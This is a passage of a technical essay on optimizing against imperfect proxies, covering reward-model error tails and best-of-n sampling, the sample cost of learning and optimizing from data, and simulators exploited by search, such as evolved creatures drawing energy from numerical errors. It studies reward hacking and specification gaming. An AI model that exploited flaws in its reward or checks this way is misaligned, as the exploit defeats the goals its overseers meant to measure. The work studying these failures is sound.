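All these guarantees for light-tailed error assume independence, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. They give an example of how fragile the guarantees are. Let V be standard normal, and let the error be normal with a standard deviation of 2 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The model is then exactly right about every exceptional option. But an option worth 1 reaches a rating of 10 with an error of 4.5 standard deviations, which has about three chances in a million, while fewer than one option in 10²³ is truly worth 10. The top ratings therefore go to mediocre options. As the threshold rises, the expected value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues state that it goes to 0, but within the mediocre range better options still need smaller errors to reach the threshold, which pushes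 the expected value towards the top of that range.

Gui and colleagues prove the general pattern for bounded values and normal error: with enough samples, best-of-n ends at the value where the error varies most. If that is a low value, the result is worse than a random choice. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the decline begins for questions with right and wrong answers. If right answers have the higher average score, μ_c against μ_w, but wrong answers have the larger spread, σ_w against σ_c, the scores of the best wrong answers catch up at about

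n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

With averages one point apart and spreads of 1.3 and 1, that is about 260 samples.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop independence in two cases. In the first, value and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. Above a high threshold m, the expected value is about

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

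They conclude that dependence between the value and the error does not change the outcome. The correlation fades but the value keeps growing, which they call benign. This relies on their assumption that the value varies more than the error, which keeps a + c positive. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, that assumption fails and the fraction is −1/4. An option with a rating of 8 is then worth −2 on average, even though the tails are normal.

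In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error has a power-law tail and is largest for the worst options. Optimization drives the value to its minimum of 0 and, surprisingly, does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. When the error is ten times its smallest possible size, the expected value is about 1/100 if the error's density falls as the cube of its size, and about 1/10,000 if it falls as the fifth power. This ordering results from how they tie error to value, so it may not hold elsewhere.

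El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. The error has a mean of zero and the same small variance at every level of value, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the selected option falls without limit. A designer who checked the error's bias and variance at every level of value would not detect the problem.

### Measuring the tails

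Strictly speaking, a reward model that reads texts of limited length can't have heavy-tailed error, because there are only finitely many such texts. But in practice, it matters whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the errors over the range an optimizer can reach.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. A small one based on Pythia 1.4B gave random sequences of tokens ratings that were approximately normally distributed. The larger Starling 7B's ratings were also approximately normal for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, but their distribution was ambiguous for 30,000 random sequences. They also searched directly for sequences that Starling rated highly, and the best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chatbot's usual output. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average rating with a KL divergence of 13 nats. This is nothing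 like the exploits in the theorem, which require very little divergence, though a better search might still find some.

These are the tails of the rating, which is value plus error. A light-tailed rating suggests that the error is light-tailed too, since a heavy tail in the error would have to be cancelled by a heavy tail in the value. Yet in experiments, training against reward models has lowered true performance, which should not happen if the error is light-tailed and independent of the value. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the error depends on the value.

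Gui and colleagues compared ratings with verified correctness, which is more direct. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, the top-rated eighth of answers was correct less often than average. With one of these models, accuracy peaked at two samples and fell 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three others, including a Starling 7B model, accuracy fell with every increase in the number of samples, by 8 to 17 points in total.

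They then used half of the data to predict where a cap on n would help in the other half. Accuracy in the top eighth predicted this very well, but so did ordinary ranking accuracy over all answers, and the difference was too small to be reliable. The spread of the top ratings alone did worse than guessing. This is evidence against judging safety from the shape of the ratings without checking any true values.

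Estimating a tail is difficult even with good data. The usual method, the Hill estimator, uses only the K most extreme observations. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that a small K makes the estimate noisy, while a large K includes ordinary observations that don't follow the tail's pattern. No estimator can detect a change in the tail beyond the sample. Gui and colleagues prove that changing the true values of the top-rated fraction δ of answers alters the expected result of best-of-n by at most nδ times the range of values. If δ is one in a million, this bound is 0.003% of the range at n = 32 but the whole range at n = 1,000,000.

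## Can enough accuracy be learned from samples?

A guarantee is useful only if someone can obtain a model that meets its conditions. The views first differ on how much data a learned model needs to meet them. Uniform accuracy can require more samples than anyone could collect. Average accuracy often requires a practical number of samples, but for some problems it is not enough for any method to find a good option.

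### The cells of a grid

Suppose the baker's recipes have d settings, each running from 0 to 1, and the baker knows only that changing each setting by at most 0.05 changes the mark by at most one point. The baker can divide each setting's range into ten equal parts, giving 10ᵈ cells, and bake the recipe at the center of each cell. Every recipe is then within 0.05 of some center in every setting, so its mark is within one point of that center's mark.

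Guaranteeing an error below one point requires a loaf from every cell. Suppose every loaf so far has earned exactly 70 and one cell contains none of them. The smoothness rule allows the marks in that cell to rise to 71 at the center or fall to 69. The data are the same in both cases, so any forecast for the center is off by at least a point in one of them. Sampling every cell means baking 1,000 loaves for three settings and ten billion for ten settings, which would take 317 years at one loaf per second.

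Krieg (2018), in *Uniform recovery of high-dimensional $C^r$-functions*, gives the cost for functions whose slope in each input is at most 1. A uniform error of ε takes about

(d/ε)ᵈ samples

up to a constant factor inside the brackets. Limits on higher derivatives lower the cost but leave it exponential. With 20 inputs, halving the error multiplies the number of samples by about a million if only the first derivatives are limited, by about 1,000 if the second derivatives are too, and by 32 if the limits extend to the fourth. Even a limit of 1 on the derivatives of every order does not remove the exponential growth, although a stricter limit on their weighted sum does.

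For these classes, as Krieg notes, estimating only the highest value to within ε takes at least as many samples as learning the whole function to within 2ε. This is because any unsampled cell may contain the peak.

Smoothness alone does not make average accuracy achievable with few samples either. If only the first derivatives are limited, a deterministic method needs about (d/ε)ᵈ samples just to estimate the function's average value, which a model with a small average error would provide. It needs this many because every cell can have its own bump. Average accuracy takes far fewer samples than uniform accuracy when the function can have a few bumps in unknown places but not one in every cell, as is the case for neural networks of a fixed size.

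### The cost for ReLU networks

Consider all ReLU networks with d inputs between 0 and 1, L layers, at most 3d units per layer, and weights between −c and c. Suppose a method can recover every one of these networks to within ε everywhere from m samples. Berner and colleagues prove that

m ≥ (Ω / (32d))ᵈ · (1/ε)ᵈ, where Ω = c^L · (3d)^(L−1) / 48

In their example, ε is 1/1024, and the bound simplifies to

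m ≥ (2 · c^L · (3d)^(L−2))ᵈ

With 15 inputs, seven layers and weights of at most 2, this is about 10¹⁶⁰ samples, far more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Yet 11,116 weights and biases completely specify a network of this size.

The proof is a version of the grid argument:

1. A small ReLU network can produce a spike, which is a function that is zero everywhere except in a tiny box. The box can be anywhere.
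2. However someone places m sample points, they leave some box with a width of the order of m^(−1/d) empty.
3. The samples are then all zero, both for the network with a spike in that box and for the network that is zero everywhere. The method returns the same model for both, so it is off by at least half the height of the spike on one of them.

Choosing each sample point based on earlier results does not help, because every result is zero until a sample lands inside the spike. Random sampling does not help either, because for any m points, at least half the boxes in a suitable grid contain none of them.

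The number of samples required depends heavily on how steep the networks can be. Each weight is limited to 2, but seven layers multiply the weights together. If every weight is 2 and every bias is zero, the output rises from 0 to about 1.6 × 10¹³ as the inputs go from 0 to 1. Networks this steep can have extremely narrow spikes. Even with the tolerance relaxed from 1/1024 to 1, learning them still takes 10¹¹⁵ samples.

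Limiting the weights more strictly has a much larger effect. If the squares of the weights in each layer can sum to at most 4, the corresponding bound is about 7 × 10¹⁵ samples for an error of 1/1024, but only five samples for an error of 0.01, which rules out almost nothing. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that under strong regularization the exponential growth is visible only at very small errors. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle when a network's steepness is unrestricted, but a much weaker one when developers have kept the network smooth.

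They also prove an upper bound. If no layer has more than B units, then

m = (d · c^L · B^(L−1) / ε)ᵈ

samples are enough. The method is again a grid: the expression d · c^L · B^(L−1) limits how steep the network can be, and the model predicts the value at a nearby sample. For the example, this gives about 10²⁴³, far above the lower bound, and Berner and colleagues conjecture that neither bound is quite the best possible. But in both bounds the guaranteed error shrinks only as m^(−1/d), as it does for a function about which we know nothing but its steepness.

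### Average accuracy costs much less

For average accuracy, a counting argument gives a manageable number of samples. Suppose a computer stores each of the 11,116 weights and biases in 32 bits. There are then 2^355,712 possible networks, and the target is one of them. The probability that a candidate wrong on more than 1% of inputs matches the target on m random samples is at most 0.99^m. With 25 million samples, this probability is negligible even when summed over all such candidates, so any network that fits all the samples is almost certainly right on at least 99% of inputs.

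The number of samples this argument requires grows in proportion to the number of weights, not exponentially with the number of input variables. But the argument does not account for computing time, and Berner and colleagues caution that finding a network that fits the data may be infeasible. It also gives no information about the remaining 1% of inputs, where a spike could be.

*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) shows that functions can be hard to learn from samples even when small networks can approximate them well. The paper considers functions for which the approximation error falls quickly as the network gets larger. However quickly it falls, guaranteeing a uniform error of ε still takes at least on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ samples. The "theory-to-practice gap" is the difference between how well a small network could represent a function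 and how well anyone can learn the function from samples.

With 20 inputs, reducing the guaranteed largest error by a factor of ten takes at least 10²⁰ times as many samples. Reducing the root-mean-square error by the same factor takes between about 66 and 100 times as many, if the networks approximate the function efficiently enough. The lower figure comes from a sharper bound in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025). The paper also covers neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input, such as the initial temperature at every point of a metal plate, and predict another, such as the temperatures an hour later. For these, the largest error cannot be guaranteed to fall as any power of the number of samples.

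### Exceptions

The spike argument does not apply to polynomials of limited degree, because a polynomial that is zero at enough well-chosen points is zero everywhere. For a polynomial of degree nine in one variable, ten points are enough, so ten exact samples determine it completely. With more inputs, a general polynomial needs as many well-chosen samples as it has coefficients. A quadratic in 20 inputs has 231 coefficients, but a polynomial of degree ten in 20 inputs has about 30 million. If only a few of the coefficients are nonzero, methods from compressed sensing can find them from far fewer samples.

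Berner and colleagues list certain kernel spaces as another exception. These are classes of functions built from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. For some of them, point samples are enough to achieve the best possible rate of uniform approximation.

Knowledge about the target can also help. If a polynomial approximates the target well, a developer can fit the polynomial first and then write it as a neural network. Most of the network's weights would then be fixed in advance, unlike in normal training. Simulators derived from known physics also start with structure that doesn't have to be learned from samples.

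### Optimization from samples

Average accuracy may not be enough, even where it is easy to learn. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) studies a task in which an algorithm receives options drawn at random from a distribution, together with their exact true values. The number of samples may grow as any fixed power of the problem size n, but not exponentially. The algorithm succeeds at level α if, with high probability, it returns an option whose expected value is at least a fraction α of the best one. It has unlimited computing time and does not have to fit a model, so an impossibility theorem for this task applies to every way of using the data, including pessimism and ranking.

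The simplest construction is in Balkanski and Singer, in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*. Imagine a machine with 10,000 switches, 100 of which are special, though nobody knows which. The aim is to minimize the running cost. If at least one special switch is off, the cost is

1/2 + (number of switches that are on) / 20,000

If all 100 special switches are on, the cost is only

(number of other switches that are on) / 20,000

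The best setting turns on the 100 special switches and nothing else, for a cost of zero.

Suppose the data consist of random settings, with each switch equally likely to be on or off. All 100 special switches are on in about one setting in 10³⁰, so even a trillion samples will almost certainly all follow the first formula. A model that uses this formula everywhere has an average error of about 4 × 10⁻³¹. But its uniform error is 0.505, and optimizing against it leads to turning every switch off, for a loss of 0.5.

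No other method can do much better, because the samples contain no information about which switches are special. Turning on all 10,000 switches includes the special ones but incurs a penalty of 0.495. Leaving some off at random reduces the penalty very little and will probably leave out a special one.

The problem is easy if the engineer can choose what to measure, and impossible otherwise. Starting with every switch on, the engineer turns one off, measures the cost, and turns it back on before trying the next. Turning off an ordinary switch lowers the cost by 0.00005, while turning off a special switch raises it to almost 1. After 10,001 measurements, the engineer knows the best setting exactly. Choosing the measurements did not help with the ReLU spikes.

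### Three impossibility theorems

This example works only for certain distributions, because an engineer who sampled settings with nearly every switch on would discover the special switches. For their main theorem, Balkanski and Singer add masking elements that hide the solution whatever distribution the samples come from. They divide n elements at random into about n/2 good ones, √n bad ones and a remainder that masks the difference. Once a set includes one masking element, good and bad elements affect the cost equally. Small sets do not distinguish them either. Any large set someone chooses to sample almost certainly contains a masking element, so the data do not show which elements to leave out.

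The resulting functions are submodular, which means that the change from adding an element never gets larger as the set grows. A computer can find the minimum of a known submodular function in polynomial time. The functions in the proof are also easy to learn on average, because each consists of three linear formulas and a rule for which one applies. But when costs lie between 0 and 1, no algorithm can use polynomially many samples to guarantee a cost much less than 1/2 above the minimum. Tossing a coin to choose between the empty set and the full set gives a cost at most 1/2 above the minimum on average, without any data.

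Maximum coverage is a similar problem that arises in advertising. A company wants to choose k of n billboards to reach as many people as possible, counting each person only once. If the company knows who sees each billboard, greedy selection again guarantees at least 63% of the best possible reach. Coverage functions can also be learned from polynomially many samples. For any distribution over sets of billboards, the learned model is within a few percent of the true reach on nearly all sets drawn from that distribution.

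In the hard cases built by Balkanski and colleagues, the billboards form groups of k. In one group, the good one, each added billboard keeps reaching new people, while in the others the gains soon shrink. The first few billboards from any group reach the same number of people, and masking billboards hide the difference in large samples. An algorithm may be able to learn the groups from the data, but not which group is good. With n billboards, there are nearly n^(1/5) groups, and no algorithm can guarantee much more than n^(−1/5) of the best possible reach, which is 10% for 100,000 billboards. This construction needs an enormous population. If the population can grow only as a power of n, the limit is 2^(−Ω(√log n)), where Ω(√log n) means at least a constant multiple of √log n. This limit falls more slowly but still goes to zero as n grows.

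Samples may not be enough even for a convex function, which is easy to minimize when it is known. Balkanski and Singer (2017) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* that getting appreciably closer than 1/2 to the minimum can take a number of samples exponential in the number of inputs, again for functions that are learnable on average. Here too, a point within 1/2 of the minimum can be found without data. If every input runs from 0 to 1, the midpoint of the region lies halfway between the best point and its mirror image. By convexity, the midpoint's cost is at most the average of their costs, so it is at most 1/2 above the minimum.

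| Problem | If the function is known | From polynomially many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum coverage | At least 63% of the best value | No fixed percentage |
| Submodular minimization, costs from 0 to 1 | Exact minimum | About 1/2 above the minimum |
| Convex minimization, costs from 0 to 1 | As close to the minimum as desired | About 1/2 above the minimum |

### A missed optimum and a limited optimizer

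The loss in the switch example is a missed opportunity. The model correctly predicts a cost of 0.5 for turning everything off. In the catalogue of a million designs, by contrast, the maximizer picked an overrated design. The impossibility theorems limit how much an optimizer can gain from the data, but they do not show that it will choose something harmful.

They are also compatible with the second view, because a quantilizer's guarantee compares it only with other rules under the same limit. For a 1% quantilizer on the switches, the regret against the best such rule is at most 4 × 10⁻²⁹. But nearly all random settings have about half the switches on, so every rule under that limit has an expected cost of at least about 0.74. The quantilizer does worse than turning every switch off, even though it meets its guarantee.

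Qian and colleagues describe a general result by Rosenfeld and colleagues. A class of functions can be optimized from samples exactly when it is learnable on average, provided the algorithm's choice is judged against the best of a random sample of options rather than the best option overall. The usefulness of average accuracy therefore depends on whether good options are common enough to appear in such a sample.

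### Problems with more structure

All these theorems concern the worst function in a class. For some narrower classes, samples are enough. If an option's value is the sum of its items' values, and each item enters a sample independently, we can estimate an item's contribution by subtracting the average value of samples without it from the average value of samples with it. Taking the k items with the highest estimates is then nearly optimal. If other items can reduce an item's contribution by at most 20%, the best possible guarantee from such samples is still 69% of the optimum.

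Uniform accuracy is also unnecessary when a set is worth as much as its single best item. Large samples nearly always contain something better than the worst items, so what those items are worth can rarely be learned from the data. But the optimizer only has to include the best item, and Balkanski and colleagues prove that it can do so from samples.

More informative data can also help. Qian and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, Chen and colleagues achieved a fixed fraction of the optimum for maximum coverage using samples that show which people each set reaches, not just how many. Qian and colleagues themselves require accuracy only along the path of the search.

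The theorem for submodular functions also applies mainly to very large problems. It covers any number of samples below e^(Ω(n^(1/4))), and for 10,000 elements, n^(1/4) is only 10. About one in a thousand sampled sets of ten elements would then avoid all the masking elements, so a large data set could well be enough to tell good elements from bad ones.

It is also uncertain how often real functions resemble the hard cases for neural networks, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether poor uniform accuracy is typical. The imitation run described earlier was one of 8,640, each using between 100 and 100,000 samples. The gap between the largest and the average error was clear across these runs, and with one input the largest errors seemed to stop shrinking as the number of samples increased. The gap therefore also occurs for functions that weren't designed for a proof, but the runs used only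 one or three inputs, so they give little evidence of how it grows with dimension.

The switch example is hard because turning on only 99 of the 100 special switches doesn't lower the cost at all. If each special switch instead lowered the cost by 0.005 on its own, the total reduction would still be 0.5, but about 10,000 random samples would be enough to identify all 100 by comparing the average cost with each switch on and off.

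## Why some physical simulators survive optimization and others are exploited

The four views also differ on whether known physics makes a simulator uniformly accurate in practice. Engineers have searched thousands of simulated designs, built the winner and found that it worked. Other searches have ended on designs that worked only because of a numerical error in the simulator. The difference is easier to explain if we know where each simulator was badly wrong and whether the search could reach those regions.

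### An antenna designed by evolution

In March 2006, NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three satellites that carried an antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who developed the antenna, say it was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The main requirement was for gain, the strength of the signal in a given direction. Engineers measure gain in decibels, where 1 dB more means about 26% more power and 3 dB more means twice the power. The gain had to be at least 0 dBic from 40° to 80° off the antenna's axis, all the way around. An ideal antenna that radiates circularly polarized waves equally in all directions has a gain of 0 dBic. The antenna also had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit into a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide.

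Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, describe the first search. Each option was a small program that built one arm of the antenna out of straight wires. One command added a wire of a given length and radius, and three others turned the direction of construction about the x, y or z axis. The program could branch, and so could the arm. Three rotated copies of the arm completed the antenna. The algorithm then bred programs for a low value of

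F = reflection × gain error × weak spots

The reflection term measured how much of the signal bounced back at the junction with the feed line. The program calculated the gain error by checking the gain every 5° and adding up the shortfalls. The last term added a fixed penalty for every direction with gain below about 0 dBic.

The team counted any gain below 0.5 dBic as a shortfall, although the mission required only 0 dBic, to leave headroom for simulation error. They also scored each design several times with small random changes to its joint angles and wire radii, and kept the worst score. This was meant to allow for imprecise manufacturing, but it also helps guard against simulator errors by lowering the scores of designs that rate well only in one exact shape.

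The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, which made it slow to simulate in full, so Lohn and colleagues modeled its top as an infinite metal plane during the search. They then recomputed good designs with a plane of the right shape and size, built the best design, and measured it in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. Its gain pattern met the requirements. The measured reflection was slightly too high, which they attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment.

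After NASA changed the mission's orbit, the antenna also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40° of its axis. The four-armed design could not provide this because its symmetry leaves a gap in the signal straight ahead, so Linden and colleagues switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branches because they had found branching antennas hard to build precisely enough. Ruling out branches probably had little effect on performance, as *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* reports that branching and unbranched designs performed very similarly in the first round.

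Because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, the new fitness function replaced the penalty for weak spots with one for uneven gain around the axis. The target was now 2 dBic at every angle up to 80°, well above the requirement. The new antenna took less than a month to evolve and prototype. It passed its test in the anechoic chamber and flew on the mission.

A contractor had also designed a conventional antenna, a helix of four wires. Each satellite needed two antennas, one on top and one on the bottom, so the team tested pairs on a mock-up of the satellite. Two conventional antennas were 38% efficient, one of each kind was 80% efficient, and two evolved antennas were 93% efficient. The comparison is imperfect because the contractor had aimed for a different gain pattern, which the mission's managers preferred but which did not strictly meet the written requirements. Although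 the evolved antenna performed well, the comparison does not show that the simulator was accurate.

### Where the antenna simulator is wrong

The ST5 team used a program called NEC, which divides each wire into short segments and calculates the current in them. In an appendix to a doctoral thesis, Linden (1997), in *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms*, collected the conditions under which an earlier version, NEC2, stops being reliable:

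- The segments are too long. They should normally be no longer than a tenth of a wavelength.
- The segments are too short for their thickness. NEC2 assumes thin wires, and for an accuracy of 1% a segment must be more than twice as long as the wire's radius. Dividing a wire more finely can therefore make the result worse.
- Two wires cross without meeting at their ends. NEC2 treats them as unconnected, and the error can be large if the point that represents one segment lies inside another.
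- Two wires run close together in parallel but have different segments.

For the ST5 antenna, the first two conditions are easy to avoid. At its transmitting frequency, a tenth of a wavelength is 3.5 mm. With a wire radius of 0.32 mm, as in an example from Lohn and colleagues, any segment between 0.64 and 3.5 mm long satisfies both rules. Crossing wires are a more serious risk, since a program that turns and branches freely can easily produce them. The first search confined each arm to its own quarter of the space, so arms could not cross one another, though an arm could still cross itself. Ruling out branches made that less likely. The fitness function had no term for invalid shapes, so preventing them depended largely on these restrictions on the search space.

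Linden also compared simulated and measured gain. One evolved antenna, a chain of crooked wires, stood on a metal plate 1.2 meters square. In a simulation with an infinite plate, the gain varied by about 1 dB across the sky above 10° elevation. The measured gain varied by about 5 dB because waves reflected from the edges of the real plate. When Linden simulated a plate of the right size, the peaks and dips appeared in the right places but were somewhat too large. That simulation took over 24 hours, compared with a few seconds for the infinite plate, and the search needed several thousand simulations.

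If one curve varies by 5 dB and the other by 1 dB, they must differ by at least 2 dB somewhere. Under the 2ε bound, an error ε of 2 dB allows a regret of 4 dB, which is a factor of 2.5 in power, so the fast simulation was not uniformly accurate by any useful standard. An error of 2 dB is also four times the 0.5 dB headroom in the first ST5 search, although the error on the satellite may have been different.

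The search still worked, probably because the error came mostly from the plate. The algorithm could change the wires but not the plate's edges, so it had little chance to exploit the error, and predicted differences between antennas could still be reliable. For example, Linden evolved Yagi antennas, the type once common on rooftops, with about 1 dB more gain than conventional ones in simulation, and measurements confirmed the improvement.

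### Creatures that gained energy from numerical errors

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who had run evolutionary algorithms in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection shows how simulators fail but can't be used to estimate how often.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, and some of those bred for swimming moved at impossible speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. The cause was Euler's method, the simplest way to calculate motion step by step. It assumes that speed and force stay constant during each step of length h. A block on a springy joint shows what goes wrong. If x is the block's distance from its resting position, v its speed and ω a number that is larger for faster vibration, the method calculates

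new x = x + h·v

new v = v − h·ω²·x

The block's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Inserting the new values, the mixed terms cancel, which leaves

new energy = (1 + h²ω²) × old energy

In reality the energy would stay the same, but Euler's method adds some at every step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a block that swings once every six seconds (ω = 1) gains only about 1% per second. One that vibrates eight times a second (ω = 50) gains 25% per step, which would multiply its energy by about five billion in a second. Euler's method was good enough for the ordinary movements Sims had in mind, but its error was enormous for rapid ones, and nothing prevented the search from trying those.

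Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator based the length of its time step on the number of cells in the body. It used shorter steps for larger bodies, on the assumption that they were less stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed these cells up, and the robots vibrated across the floor on the energy from the pushes.

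A cell moving down at speed v can sink as far as v·h below the surface, where h is the length of a time step, before the program applies an upward force. If that force is proportional to depth, as in a spring, the energy it supplies grows with the square of the depth. A step ten times as long can therefore supply a hundred times as much spurious energy. The robots' shape determined h, so the search could increase the error by removing cells.

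Other cases in the collection involve extreme values. Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the brakes that stop an aircraft on a carrier. The highest-scoring controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and became zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle landing. William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms using a model that physicists had checked carefully. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists had not thought to exclude.

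Fixing the errors sometimes worked. Sims fixed the faulty parts of the simulator, including a bug that threw creatures into the air when two corners of their own bodies touched, and later creatures moved in physically plausible ways. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum body size and changed the rule for the time step. But with the carbon atoms, the search found another violation of physics after the first correction, and the physicists ended the collaboration. A few rounds of search and repair can remove the errors found, but they do not show how many are left.

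### Airfoils with one, two and six bumps

Optimization can also produce a bad design when the simulator is right about every case it calculates, if those cases are too few. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) tried to improve a wing section he had designed for *Daedalus*, a human-powered aircraft. The program minimized drag at a single value of lift and raised a small bump on the surface exactly where it reduced turbulence for that lift. Drela reports a 13% reduction in drag, but the printed coefficients, 0.0994 before and 0.0836 after, give 16%. The bump hurt performance at other values of lift, and in practice the new wing was worse than the old one.

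Optimizing for two values of lift produced two bumps, and optimizing for six produced six. The calculations were correct, and Drela attributed the bumps to how the problem was formulated. The true objective was low drag over the whole flying range, but the program used drag at a few values of lift as a proxy. Giving it more freedom over the shape made this worse, because it could then place narrow bumps that helped only at those values. With six values, the drag penalty between them was much smaller, and Drela thought that even denser sampling would probably remove the bumps.

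### Simulation optimization bias

A robot's control policy usually learns by trial and error in a simulator, since real robots are slow and break easily. But the simulator's masses, friction coefficients and delays are estimates, and the policy can come to depend on their exact values.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias. Let ξ stand for the unknown physical parameters and J(θ, ξ) for the score of policy θ when those parameters apply. Someone draws n sets of parameters at random, builds a simulator from each and chooses the policy with the highest average score, Ĵₙ(θ). The bias is

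E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)]

The first term is the best policy's apparent score, averaged over possible draws. The second is the highest average score that any policy can actually achieve over all parameters. The bias is never negative, by the same argument as for the optimizer's curse.

For example, suppose a floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough, and a robot can use one of three gaits. The first scores 1 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, the second does the opposite, and the third scores 0.6 on both. The third is best, because it averages 0.6 and the others average 0.5. With a single simulated floor, one of the specialized gaits always scores 1, so the bias is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With two random floors it averages 0.2, with three 0.15, and with ten about 0.05. With many floors, a specialized gait is unlikely to win.

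Training on many random versions of a simulator is called domain randomization. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias never increases with the number of simulators, n. The average score over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of the n + 1 averages obtained by leaving out one simulator at a time. The maximum of this mean is at most the mean of the maxima, and each of those maxima has the same expected value as the best score with n simulators. Adding a simulator therefore cannot raise the expected best score, and the second term in the definition of the bias does not depend on n.

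They use this to decide when to stop training. After training a candidate policy on one set of simulators, they train several reference policies, each on a new set, and measure how much better each reference does than the candidate on that reference's set. If the difference may still be too large, they start again with more simulators.

The team tested policies, without further training, on two real devices, a tilting plate that had to roll a ball to its center and a moving cart that had to keep a pole upright. A policy trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameters solved both tasks in simulation but failed in 38 of 40 trials with the real ball and in all ten with the real pole. Policies trained with randomization succeeded in most cases. They did worse on the cart than on the plate, probably because no version of the simulator captured how a worn plastic gear behaved.

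A larger experiment suggests that a small simulator error can be enough to make a policy fail. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, adjusted the randomization according to how well the resulting policies did on the real robot. They tested 20 policies per method, five times each, in 700 trials across two tasks. On one task, swinging up and balancing a pendulum on a rotating arm, the method settled on average lengths and masses within 10% of the data-sheet values, yet policies trained on the data-sheet values alone failed completely. Randomization with a fixed distribution usually succeeded on this task, but its results varied much more than those of the adjusted version.

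### What randomization can and cannot cover

The bias shrinks relative to the range of simulators, but we can infer nothing about reality from this unless reality lies within that range. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real robot.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, compare the policy that is best on average over all the simulators with the best policy for the real world. They prove that if the real world matches one of a finite set of simulators, the first policy's loss over H steps grows at most like √H, ignoring other factors. If each step earns up to 1 point, the loss is on the order of 100 points in 10,000 steps, or about 1% of the maximum. If the simulators are clearly distinguishable, the loss grows only like the cube of log H.

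This works because the policy can remember what has happened, so it can use its first steps to find out which simulator matches its surroundings and then act accordingly. The proof therefore also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. Without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H, since one early mistake, such as falling down a staircase, may be impossible to undo.

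Training over a range of simulator parameters that includes the real values is not always enough to produce a policy that works well in reality. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, trained policies to control a simulated pendulum and tested them on a second simulator with a different mass and length, which stood in for reality. Scores were negative, and values closer to zero were better. Policies trained on the wrong mass and length scored −771 on average. Randomizing over a wide range that included the right values gave −749, which is no real improvement. Estimating the mass and length from ten short test runs and training on those estimates gave −344. Adding randomization around the estimates made the score worse.

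Rizvi and Tomar explain that one policy for the whole range was mediocre everywhere. Part of the reason may be that the standard form of their training algorithm produces policies without memory. But their test favored measurement, because both simulators used the same equations and only the mass and length were unknown. As they point out, estimating mass and length can't correct for friction or delays that the equations leave out, and randomization may be more useful in those cases.

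Randomization can also target the worst cases instead of the average, which makes it a form of pessimism. In simulated tests by Muratore and colleagues, a method of this kind did better with difficult parameters, such as low friction, but worse with normal ones.

### Simulation-trained robots in 2025 and 2026

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) describes policies trained in simulation that have controlled legged robots on difficult terrain, assembled parts and flown racing drones faster than human champions. Yet simulators still treat flexible parts as rigid, most leave out the drop in a battery's voltage under load, and they usually assume that motors respond instantly. Contact is especially difficult to simulate because real surfaces deform, stick and slip in ways that take too long to calculate exactly. The survey warns that a policy can do very well in simulation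 just by exploiting such inaccuracies, and may then endanger the robot and people nearby.

Randomization alone was often not enough. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a four-legged robot whose policy transferred only after engineers improved its motor model and randomized what was still uncertain. Another team replaced the motor equations with a neural network trained on measurements of the real motors, and the policies then worked on the robot without further training, even for getting up after a fall. The champion drone also relied on corrections from real flights. Adjusting the randomization ranges automatically does not remove the limitation, because it affects only the parameters that someone chose to randomize (*Physical AI*, 2026).

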